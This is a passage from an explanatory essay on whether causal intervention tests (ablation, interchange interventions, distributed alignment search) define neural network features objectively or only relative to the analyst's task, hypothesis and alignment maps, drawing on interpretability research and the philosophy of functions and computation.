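# Whether causal definitions of neural network features depend on the task and hypothesis chosen

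## How an intervention test decides what counts as a feature

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is a part of a network's internal state that carries information the network uses, such as whether a word is a noun or what year a person was born. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why networks give the outputs they do, describe many of their findings in terms of features but have no agreed definition of one. Under a popular family of causal definitions, a candidate counts as a feature if deliberately changing it while the network runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. To run this test, researchers have to choose the behaviour, the hypothesis, the inputs and the replacement value. Different choices can let different candidates pass, so it is unclear whether passing is a fact about the network alone.

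### What there is inside a network to test

A neural network turns an input into an output in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the previous layer's list, and each position in the list is a neuron. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list for each token. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each token. The heads, MLP blocks and connections between them are the network's components, and the architecture determines what they are and how many there are.

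Features need not correspond to individual components or neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, recall a finding from the 1980s that one neuron often takes part in representing several concepts. Researchers therefore also look at directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and at subspaces, which several directions span. A layer of 768 neurons has infinitely many directions. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out that a researcher can therefore search single neurons exhaustively but needs an additional tool, such as a trained classifier, to find a direction. The term "candidate variable" covers all of these options, from one neuron to the whole output of a head.

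### Readable is not the same as used

The older way to look for features was to train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that anything later in the network uses it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses the information that probes can read from it. Their probe could tell from the last layer whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then deleted the 36 directions that such probes relied on, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Coarse part of speech was about as readable, at 92%, but deleting it cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions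 left it at 90%. Across the six properties they tried, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy. The team suggested that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the finding covers only use from the last layer onward.

More recent work explains one way the gap arises. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted a linear probe for birth year in the language model Llama-2-7B. Along any one principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated axes along which they vary), the probe's weight is

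w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. With λ at zero, a direction that hardly varies gets a huge weight from a trace of accidental covariance. When the team copied the activation's value along the unpenalised probe's direction from one person to another, the model's guess at the decade of birth ended up as far from the second person's decade as if they had done nothing (a mean squared error of 13.7 in both cases). A penalised probe brought the error down to 7.1, and a direction that they fitted to the intervention itself brought it to 6.4. So even the best direction only halves the error. The trouble is not simply overfitting, either: in a small transformer, the unpenalised probe beat the penalised one on fresh data and still had no effect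 on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points the same way for many of the features on which probes put weight.

### Ablation and interchange

The causal test comes in two forms. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a variable's value with one meant to carry no information about the input, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much worse the network does. For a candidate variable V and a loss L (any measure of error), the loss gap is

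Δ(V) = L(network with V ablated) − L(intact network)

A large gap counts as evidence that the behaviour depends on V. The replacement may be zero, the mean of V over some set of inputs, the value of V on another input chosen at random, or a constant fitted to minimise the gap. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the fitted constant and proves that it gives the smallest gap of the four. The choice of replacement can change which candidates pass the test.

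An ablation can show that the network needs a variable, but it shows little about what the variable stands for. Researchers investigate that with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, the base, but set the variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. A hypothesis about what the variable stands for then predicts a specific output, usually one that is correct for neither input.

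The Stanford AI Lab gives an arithmetic example in which a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a+b)+c and that a particular activation holds the intermediate sum a+b. The base input is (1, 3, 5), with output 9, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with output 15. The intermediate sum is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activation with its value from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9+5 = 14, so an output of 14 is some evidence for it.

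Other hypotheses also add the numbers correctly, and on the same pair of inputs they predict different results:

| Candidate algorithm | Intermediate value on base | On source | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a+b)+c | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| (a+c)+b | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| a+(b+c) | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| all three at once | 9 | 15 | 15 |

Every row applies the same intervention to the network, and only the output that counts as a pass changes. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this comparison on GPT-2 small, a real language model from 2019, testing it against algorithms that differ in which pair of numbers they add first.

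A single pair of inputs is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the candidate algorithm predicts. An IIA of 1 means the output matched the prediction after every swap, while guessing scores about 0.5 on a task with two equally common answers.

### Causal abstraction and the search for an alignment

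IIA approximates a stricter relation called causal abstraction. Write N(x; V ← v) for the network's state on input x with V set to v, and A(x; X ← u) for the algorithm's state with its variable X set to u. Let τ be a function that translates network states into the algorithm's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every setting of the matched variables,

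τ(N(x; V ← v)) = A(τ(x); X ← τ(v))

Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) state in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that this relation is "always relative to a specific alignment", meaning a pairing of the algorithm's variables with parts of the network.

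Their toy example shows that the test's result depends on how the algorithm's variables are paired with parts of the network. A network computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ stands for p, and we copy its value from the source input (1, 1) into a run on the base input (0, 1). The algorithm now has p and q both true, so it predicts "true". But the network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so it outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails. The two neurons are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation and swap the first of the new coordinates instead, the same network outputs "true" here and matches the algorithm on every other swap as well.

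An alignment map is a reversible function that re-describes the activations in new coordinates. In the toy network, a person can see which rotation to use. In a real network, Geiger, Wu and their colleagues find it by training, a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher first chooses a candidate algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates each of the algorithm's variables may occupy. For each pair of base and source, the algorithm gives the output that should follow the swap. DAS rotates the network's activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back, finishes the run and compares the result with that target. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation over many pairs to reduce the error, while the network and the algorithm stay frozen. The remaining coordinates keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on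 neural networks* (2025) treats these coordinates as a separate subspace for activity that does not matter to the behaviour.

DAS finds structure that neuron-by-neuron searches miss. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z), then tested whether it implements an algorithm that computes the two inner equalities first. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best grouping of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60 and the grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. IIA also depended on the size of the subspace. In the first layer of the 16-neuron network, it was 0.88 with one coordinate and 1.00 with eight. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later made the subspace size a learned parameter. Geiger and colleagues also tested a rival algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of w. It solves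 the task equally well, but its IIA never rose far above 0.5.

This last result is important for the charge of circularity because it shows that a hypothesis can fail the test, at least when the map is a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a perfect alignment always exists if the map is unrestricted. In either case, the analyst must specify an algorithm before running DAS, because the algorithm determines the training targets. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where".

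### A standard test case

Many experiments on these questions use one small language task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

and asked how it arrives at "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name. Their metric is the logit difference: the score the network gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one, before it turns scores into probabilities. The average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name came out ahead in 99.3% of cases. Their candidate algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, drop any that occurs twice, output the one that remains. They traced the behaviour to a circuit (a subset of components claimed to be enough for it) of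 26 attention heads. Researchers were still working with the task in 2026, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) went back to it with learned sparse features in place of heads.

To ablate a head, the team needed activations from sentences in which the task has no answer. They kept each sentence's grammar and put in three unrelated names, for example

*When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to*

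and replaced a head's output with its average over such sentences. They had a reason for not averaging over the original sentences. In all of those, some name occurs twice, so the average would still carry the information that a name is repeated, and the network could go on using it. An ablation of this kind removes only what varies within the reference set. What counts as "the information in this head" thus depends partly on which sentences the researcher wrote.

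### What the analyst has to fix

Wang and colleagues had to settle several things before any head could pass or fail, and so does everyone who runs such a test.

| Choice | Symbol | In the indirect object study |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and metric | B, m | Completing the sentence with the right name; logit difference |
| Candidate algorithm | A | Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other |
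| Class of alignment maps | Φ | No re-description: the units are whole heads |
| Input distribution | D | Sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects |
| Ablation value | r | Mean over three-name sentences from the same template |
| Pass threshold | η | A "large drop" in logit difference |

The verdict is then a relation between the candidate variable V, the network N and everything in the table:

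Passes(V, N; B, m, A, Φ, D, r, η)

Some tests require less to be specified than others. An interchange intervention takes its replacement value from the source input, so specifying r only requires a rule for pairing inputs. A plain ablation needs almost no algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, model it with a single on/off switch. But every version of the test needs a behaviour, a set of inputs and a threshold.

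The field's formal definitions already depend on choices made by the researcher. The indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues take as the common measure of causal importance, is a function of the metric, the input, the variable, its natural value and its replacement. The general definition of approximate abstraction in *Causal Abstraction* requires a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions, a summary statistic and a cutoff η. It leaves all four to the user, on the grounds that the right standard of accuracy depends on the situation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about circuits in *Position*, where they write that an ablation result is "an intervention effect for the chosen ablation" and does not yet show that the behaviour is localised to that one place.

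### From heads to directions

Most of the evidence on how ablation choices affect test results comes from attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. On most current accounts, however, features are directions or subspaces. Wang and colleagues call their circuits "more coarse-grained" than circuits whose nodes are features.

The relation above applies equally to directions, since a direction has a value on each input and anyone who ablates it must replace that value with another. *Causal Abstraction* defines neurons, orthogonal directions and heads alike as separable parts that a researcher can intervene on independently. But a single direction may hold only a small part of a layer's activity, so we should not expect a gap measured on a head's whole output to predict the gap for a direction. Deleting many directions at once creates another problem. To erase grammatical dependency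 labels from BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions alone lowered it to 12%. They concluded that BERT relies on the labels, but the five-point difference from the random control seems a thin basis for that claim.

If an attention head passes under one ablation value and fails under another, its importance is in doubt, but it is still a head. The same change in a direction's result puts in doubt whether it is a feature at all, because every layer has infinitely many directions and, on the causal definition, one counts as a feature only if it passes the test.

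Even a perfect score can leave it unclear which feature the researcher has found. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and their colleagues took a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two differ by a single word. They found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 1.00. They then split the subspace in two and found that the parts matched the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace can therefore be described as holding either the relation between the words or the words' identities, from which later layers could work out the relation. The team preferred the second description, which the finer test supported, but they could run that test only after thinking of that description.

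When researchers report that a network has a feature for birth year, or for entailment, they mention only the network and the feature. But the result of the test behind that claim also depends on half a dozen other things, each chosen by the analyst. Can such a test define what a feature is, or does it only measure how well a variable fits the analyst's hypothesis?

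## The view that features are properly defined relative to a task

Suppose a researcher reports that a language model has a feature for birth year. She chose that variable before she looked inside the model. She then wrote pairs of prompts about people born in different years, worked out which answer the model should give if one person's birth year were replaced with the other's, and trained a rotation until swapping a few coordinates produced those answers. A critic of the causal definition can argue that she has only scored her own hypothesis, because she supplied the variable, the inputs and the training targets, and the search could not have found a variable she had not named.

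Defenders of the causal definition can accept nearly all of this description and deny that it is a problem. They hold that a feature is always a feature for some task, much as an organ has a function only within some system.

### Circularity and relativity

The critic complains both that the test is circular, because it presupposes its result, and that it is relative, because its verdict depends on parameters. Let c stand for all the choices behind a test, from the behaviour to the pass threshold. The test is circular at c if every network that performs the behaviour contains some variable that passes at c, because passing then adds nothing to what the behaviour already showed. The test is relative if the same variable in the same network passes at c and fails under some other set of choices.

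A test can be relative without being circular. A car's speed relative to the road differs from its speed relative to the lorry beside it, but choosing which speed to measure doesn't determine its value. A test that every candidate passes, whatever the analyst chooses, is circular but not relative.

The defence of this view is that causal tests are relative but not circular when researchers choose sensibly. Once the analyst has fixed c, the network's weights determine its output after every swap, and that output may contradict the hypothesis. The rival algorithm in the equality experiment failed in this way. The protection against circularity comes largely from the class of alignment maps, which is one item in c, because almost any hypothesis passes if the maps are unrestricted.

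### Functions within a system

This kind of relativity is normal when scientists explain what a part does for a larger whole. In the classic account, *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a part's function helps explain how the system containing it can do something. Most philosophers writing about functions at the time assumed instead that stating a thing's function explains why it is there. Cummins objected that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there.

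His example is an assembly line. The line can make its product because its workers and machines can each do a simpler task, and they do these tasks in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but his function is whichever of them we cite to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be his function for another.

Cummins's definition of function includes this relativity. A part x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and A adequately explains the capacity to ψ partly by appeal to x's capacity to φ. In the causal test for features, the system is the network, ψ is the behaviour, A is the candidate algorithm, and x is a candidate variable whose φ-ing is carrying some intermediate value. Cummins also explains why people often omit the reference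 to an analysis. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without any context because everyone has the circulation of the blood in mind. "The model has a birth-year feature" may sound complete for a similar reason.

Cummins saw that his definition might be too permissive. Each part of the circulatory system adds a noise to the system's characteristic sound, and the heart adds the throb. But that seems a poor reason to say that the heart's function is to throb audibly. He answers that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's capacity, different in kind from it, and need complex organisation to produce it. He concedes that this is a matter of degree. By his standard, an algorithm whose only internal variable is the final answer explains very little, even if it passes every swap test.

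Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, regards Cummins's three marks as symptoms of a good analysis and argues that they come from the organisation of a mechanism, meaning which parts act on which others, where, and in what order. Researchers test claims about a part's role by removing parts, moving them or substituting one for another, which is close to what ablations and interchange interventions do. Craver also distinguishes several ways of describing the same part. We can say that the heart distributes oxygen, pumps blood around the body, expels blood, or contracts. The first three descriptions depend on context because they mention things outside the heart, while the last treats the heart in isolation. He calls such descriptions perspectives on an activity and denies that they are levels of nature. He also holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something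 that one wants to understand, which need not be good for the organism, since heart disease has mechanisms too.

Critics find this too permissive, because researchers who study a paralysing disease could then say that causing paralysis is a function of the muscle receptor involved. But the dependence on a phenomenon is not itself very controversial. Coelho Mollo, who opposes perspectivalism about computation in *Against computational perspectivalism*, also takes mechanisms to be mechanisms for a certain phenomenon. Davies (2014), in *Functions*, denies that being relative implies being dependent on a mind. The heart has its function relative to the circulatory system, and the circulatory system has one relative to keeping the animal alive, but both would do what they do even if nobody existed to study them.

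In the case of neural networks, the analogy supports the defence only part of the way.

Cummins's definition mentions a capacity and an analysis, which correspond to the behaviour and the candidate algorithm. It doesn't mention an ablation value or a class of alignment maps, so a defender needs some other reason to think it harmless for features to depend on those. The comparison is weakest on how the parts are identified. An anatomist can pick out a heart before knowing what it does, and Craver's isolated description stops at the heart's surface. A direction in a layer has no such boundary, and on the causal definition only its function marks it out as a feature.

 

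Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, offer a partial reply. They reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. They compare this to biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as correct. This makes the lack of ready-made parts less worrying, but the analogy is limited because biologists who disagree about levels can usually still agree on where an organ such as the heart is.

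### What a computational explanation requires

Cummins wrote about capacities in general, while Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes to explain a capacity by saying that a system runs an algorithm. They treat this as a kind of causal explanation, which should identify what makes a difference to the output, show what would happen if things were different, and give some control over the system.

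On this account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some permitted translation, which serves as the alignment map. The definition does not specify which translations are permitted, so whether a system implements an algorithm depends on that choice.

They show how much depends on the class with two small circuits for the equality task from the DAS experiment. The input might be four pictures, two of shapes and two of faces. The first circuit computes P, whether the shapes match, and Q, whether the faces match, and answers yes if P and Q agree. The second circuit also computes P but doesn't use it to get the answer, R, which it computes directly from all four pictures. It has no variable for whether the faces match, but an analyst can still work that out, because the faces match exactly when P and R agree.

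Changing P can change the first circuit's answer but never the second's. Yet the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm if the analyst may rewrite rules as well as set values. To imitate setting P to "no match", she fixes P at that value and gives R a new rule that uses only the faces and outputs yes when they differ. Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation, relative to a class of translations that allows it, but add that we might still not want to explain the circuit's success this way.

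Computational explanations usually involve representation because they include claims about what their variables stand for. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for representation. Q represents "the faces match" if it carries information about whether they match, the system uses that information for the task, and Q could misrepresent whether they match. Given what the inputs and output mean, Q's role in the algorithm ensures that the first two conditions are met, and any part of a network that plays this role inherits Q's content.

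The condition about error is harder to meet without a choice by the analyst. A network might follow the algorithm except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as matching. A slightly longer algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no internal mistake. We can therefore say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one.

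Prediction can justify such a preference. Geiger and colleagues doubt that we could ask for more than implementation when explaining one sharply defined behaviour of one network at one time. But researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. A child who has learned the general algorithm should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If she fails, her internal variable stood for sameness within a limited domain at best. This kind of task-relativity is more demanding than the kind the critic had in mind, because the task extends well beyond the prompts used to find the variable. Geiger and colleagues raise this problem for trained searches such as DAS, which may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used in training.

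### Defining the variable first

Some interpretability researchers argue that the analyst's judgement enters even earlier, when the variables are chosen. Causal inference, the body of methods for estimating how much one variable affects another, takes its variables as given. In epidemiology, the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how obesity would change, over what period and by what means. Similarly, the claim "this attention head makes the model truthful" is indefinite until someone defines "truthful", and that definition cannot be derived from results about the head. Methods that learn variables without labels still require someone to choose the data and the constraints that the learned variables must satisfy.

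These researchers propose openness as the remedy. They would describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model judge which texts fit the description, and have people check a sample of perhaps a hundred judgements. They would then publish the description and the checking procedure, which they consider more valuable than the code. Their model is John Snow, who traced London's cholera in 1854 by asking door to door which company supplied the water.

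This would make results easier to dispute and repeat. It would also expose cases in which two groups use one word for different variables. But checking labels only establishes what "truthful" covers, not whether the network computes with such a variable. Two laboratories could publish faultless procedures for different variables, and each could find its own variable in the network.

### One layer with two sets of features

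A toy example shows how that can happen. A network looks at pictures of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs and names what it sees. At one layer, suppose its activation is

a = c·u + s·v

where u and v are directions, c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is +1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. The layer then has two features, colour and shape. It could equally have four, one for each kind of object: u + v for red cubes, u − v for red eggs, −u + v for blue cubes and −u − v for blue eggs. If the network has only ever seen twenty pictures, a list of twenty memorised cases describes its behaviour too.

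Swapping both coordinates does not distinguish between the first two descriptions. If the base is a red cube and the source a blue egg, both predict the answer "blue egg". Swapping only the coordinate along u changes the answer to "blue cube", which the two-feature description predicts directly. An algorithm whose single variable is the kind of object has no step that corresponds to swapping one coordinate. This finer test therefore favours colour and shape, but, as with the entailment variable in BERT, only an analyst who has already thought of those features will run it. The single-variable description can be the better one if the layer records further facts about each kind, such as that blue eggs tend to be furry. The four vectors then no longer lie in one plane, and two features leave out some of the information.

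Which description is better may depend on its purpose. Someone who wants to check that the network is reliable can test the four kinds separately, if the network responds to all members of a kind in the same way. Someone who wants to predict its response to an unfamiliar combination will probably do better with colour and shape. Williams and colleagues note that "feature" sometimes means a property of the input and sometimes the internal state that carries it. The two descriptions divide the contents differently but refer to the same region of the layer.

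Not every such disagreement is so easygoing. Researchers have explained the MLP block of one small network, which does modular addition, in three successive ways. They first found that it behaves as if it multiplies sines and cosines. One of them later suggested that it forms each product from two squares, using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Further work found that it approximates an integral instead. The researchers treated the explanation involving squares as a mistake rather than as a second perspective. So at least in a network this small, people who study mechanisms behave as though some descriptions of the steps are wrong, even when they match the network's inputs and outputs.

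### Settling the choices by convention

If researchers can't avoid these choices, they can at least all make the same ones. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tests from 2025, supplies the tasks, language models and target variables, and pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual input that provides the replacement values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. Contestants who look for a variable submit an alignment map and the coordinates they think hold the variable, and their submissions are scored by IIA.

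One task asks about cities, for example which continent Paris is on, and tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a city from the others. For Llama-3.1 8B the scores, in per cent, were as follows, with the average over layers first and the best layer in brackets:

| Attribute | Copying the whole activation | DAS | DAS with a non-linear network in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 83 (89) |
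| Country | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |

No method scored near 100, so methods can fail this test. DAS scored even lower, 31% on Gemma-2 2B, for the variable that represents carrying the one in an addition task. The columns are also comparable, unlike many results from separate papers, because every method was tested on the same inputs.

The benchmark still lets contestants choose the class of alignment maps, and circularity depends on that choice. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible non-linear maps can locate potentially any variable, including ones not in the model, and they ask for further checks before anyone takes the gains in the last column at face value.

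Even researchers who agree on the inputs may still want a circuit for different purposes. The benchmark therefore has two scores for circuits, one for finding components that help the model do the task and one for matching the full model's behaviour, good or bad. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, one version of a method for rating connections does better than another on the first score (1.16 against 0.77, where higher is better) but worse on the second (0.08 against 0.05, where lower is better). Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

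### Whether the possibility of failure is enough

The defence relies on the possibility of a negative test result, so its strength depends on how hard the test is to pass. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, copying the whole activation vector in Gemma-2 changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time on average over layers, and 100% at the best layer. Nobody would call the whole vector a feature for the answer. A perfect score is easy to get if the analyst can use every coordinate and pick the layer afterwards, so it should be compared with the score from swapping the whole vector.

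Negative results can also be ambiguous. A low IIA may mean that the network does not follow the algorithm, but it may also mean that the variable is in another layer or that the search stopped too early. A negative result also removes one hypothesis without suggesting a replacement. The researcher with the birth-year feature could have failed, which answers the charge of circularity as long as her class of maps was narrow enough. But she could have found only what she had already named.

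For each set of choices a researcher might make, some variables pass the test and others fail. The complete record of which variables pass under which choices depends only on the network. But nobody has that record, and "the model has a birth-year feature" is not an entry in it, since every entry specifies a set of choices. A defender can state the choices, as Cummins does for functions, and claim only that a variable carries birth year for these prompts, under this algorithm and this kind of swap. Or she can leave them out and claim that the result would hold under most reasonable choices.

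The second claim is much stronger, and the comparison with speed does not support it. If we know the speeds of a car and a lorry relative to the road, we can subtract one from the other to find the car's speed relative to the lorry. But no known rule converts a variable's score under one algorithm, set of prompts or ablation value into its score under another, so researchers have to run the test again.

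## The view that too many algorithms pass the test

Defenders of task-relative features rely on the fact that a hypothesis can fail the causal test. Critics reply that under some ordinary choices almost every hypothesis passes, so passing gives little information about the network. Philosophers had much the same argument about computation in general decades before researchers began running interchange interventions.

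### Rocks, walls and word processors

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a simple machine that steps through a fixed list of states. For example, suppose a machine alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so over four seconds it passes through four different states, r₁ to r₄. If we define "A" as "r₁ or r₃" and "B" as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

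Many philosophers concluded that such mappings are too loose to count. David Chalmers objected in the 1990s that the rock's mapping covers only the states that occurred, whereas a program also determines what would follow from states the machine never enters. He required the machine's state to have several components, each matched to its own part of the physical system, with the same causal relations among the parts as among the components. Geiger, Harding and Icard, whose account of implementation is close to his, say it is generally presumed that causal conditions like these would block the argument.

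Interchange interventions provide such a condition, because they test what a network does in states it would not enter by itself. But Denis Sutter and three colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this condition is too weak on its own. If the analyst may use any alignment map, then under fairly mild assumptions a network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm that solves it.

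### Building a map for any algorithm

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that they could form a list, even an endless one. All texts could, and so could all images of a given size.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some state of the layer leads to it, though perhaps no input ever produces that state.
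4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one. The third can fail in a language model because the final layer may be unable to rank some token first, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. If all five assumptions hold, any algorithm for the task reaches an IIA of 1 under some alignment map. The result covers swaps between values that real inputs produce, including swaps on top of earlier swaps, but not arbitrary values that an analyst might set by hand.

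A simple example shows how the proof works. A network computes XOR ("p or q but not both") for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one of its layers has two neurons. The candidate algorithm stores p in an intermediate variable X and then combines X with q.

We first label each of the layer's four hidden states with two coordinates: (1,1) for input 00, (2,2) for 01, (3,3) for 10 and (4,4) for 11. Either coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate holds X, so 1 or 2 means p = 0, and 3 or 4 means p = 1. The second, spare coordinate keeps its base value during a swap.

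If 01 is the base and 10 is the source, the swap produces the label (3,2). No input has that label, so we can still choose which state of the real neurons it stands for. The algorithm takes X = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it predicts the output 0. We therefore let (3,2) stand for an unused hidden state from which the rest of the network outputs 0. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Small changes to the state don't change the output, so there is a whole region of such states, with room for all twelve mixed labels. Each label gets its own state, so the map is invertible, and every swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

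Suppose the analyst prefers an algorithm in which X stores q, or one in which X stores the final answer. The labels can stay the same, and only the outputs that the mixed labels must lead to change. For the base 01 they are:

| Source | Label after the swap | Output needed if X stores p | If X stores q | If X stores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1,2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | (3,2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
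| 11 | (4,2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three algorithms give different results for these swaps, yet the same network passes the test for each of them, under a different map. The construction requires only that the network's four hidden states differ and that both outputs are reachable, regardless of how the network computes its answer. In effect, the analyst builds the algorithm's predictions into the map, and the test then recovers them. In deeper networks, Sutter and colleagues repeat the step at each layer, using the spare coordinates to carry forward the information that later variables need.

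A rotation leaves far less freedom because it moves all the layer's states together. Placing the four real states also fixes which state (3,2) stands for, and the network's output from that state may contradict the algorithm.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. To build one as above, we would have to know every hidden state that the inputs produce, and the network's output for many hidden states that the inputs don't produce. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't imply that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of swaps, or that a learned map would work on inputs outside the training set.

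### What powerful maps find in practice

To see which maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with three classes of map. The first left the neurons unchanged, the second allowed rotations, and the third used a reversible neural network, in which every step has an exact inverse. They scored each map on swaps they had not used to train it.

They began with the earlier equality task, which compares (w = x) with (y = z). With rotations, the algorithms that compute one or both of the inner equalities scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two. This matched earlier work, and a researcher could easily conclude that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them by the third layer. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The most powerful maps also exceeded 80% IIA in untrained networks with random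 weights, on a task where guessing scores about 50%.

One algorithm, which stores the identity of w, still failed. Its IIA stayed near 50% under all three classes of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state among 1,280,000, so the information about w was still there. When trained on that many swaps, the non-linear map couldn't fit even its training data (at most 55%). When trained on only 1,000, it fitted them almost perfectly (over 99%). They concluded that the map was probably too small.

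Their measurements also suggest why the job was hard. By the third layer, the closest pair of inputs that agreed on both equalities lay about 45 times closer together than the closest pair that did not, whereas at the input the ratio was about two. The network had brought inputs closer together when they differed in w but not in anything the task required. The low score does reflect this property of the network, but it is a matter of degree, since a larger map might have separated the inputs again. This weakens the earlier evidence that hypotheses can fail, because the rival algorithm's failure holds for maps up to a certain size, which the analyst chooses.

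The most telling experiment uses networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of items, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm works out whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either is true. The other works out whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers yes if both are true. The team trained some networks so that swapping designated second-layer neurons had the effects expected under the first algorithm, and trained others the same way for the second.

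With rotations, the algorithm that a network had learned scored perfectly in the second layer, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in networks of the first kind and about 65% in networks of the second. With non-linear maps, the gap nearly disappeared, and both algorithms passed in both kinds of network. This is good evidence that a powerful map can find an algorithm that the network does not use. The evidence that rotations avoid this problem is weaker, because training had placed the variables in separate neurons, where simple maps work best.

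### Random language models and new names

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on the task of working out who receives the drink. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair, and it outputs the other name. They tested it on four models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Only the two largest learned the task.

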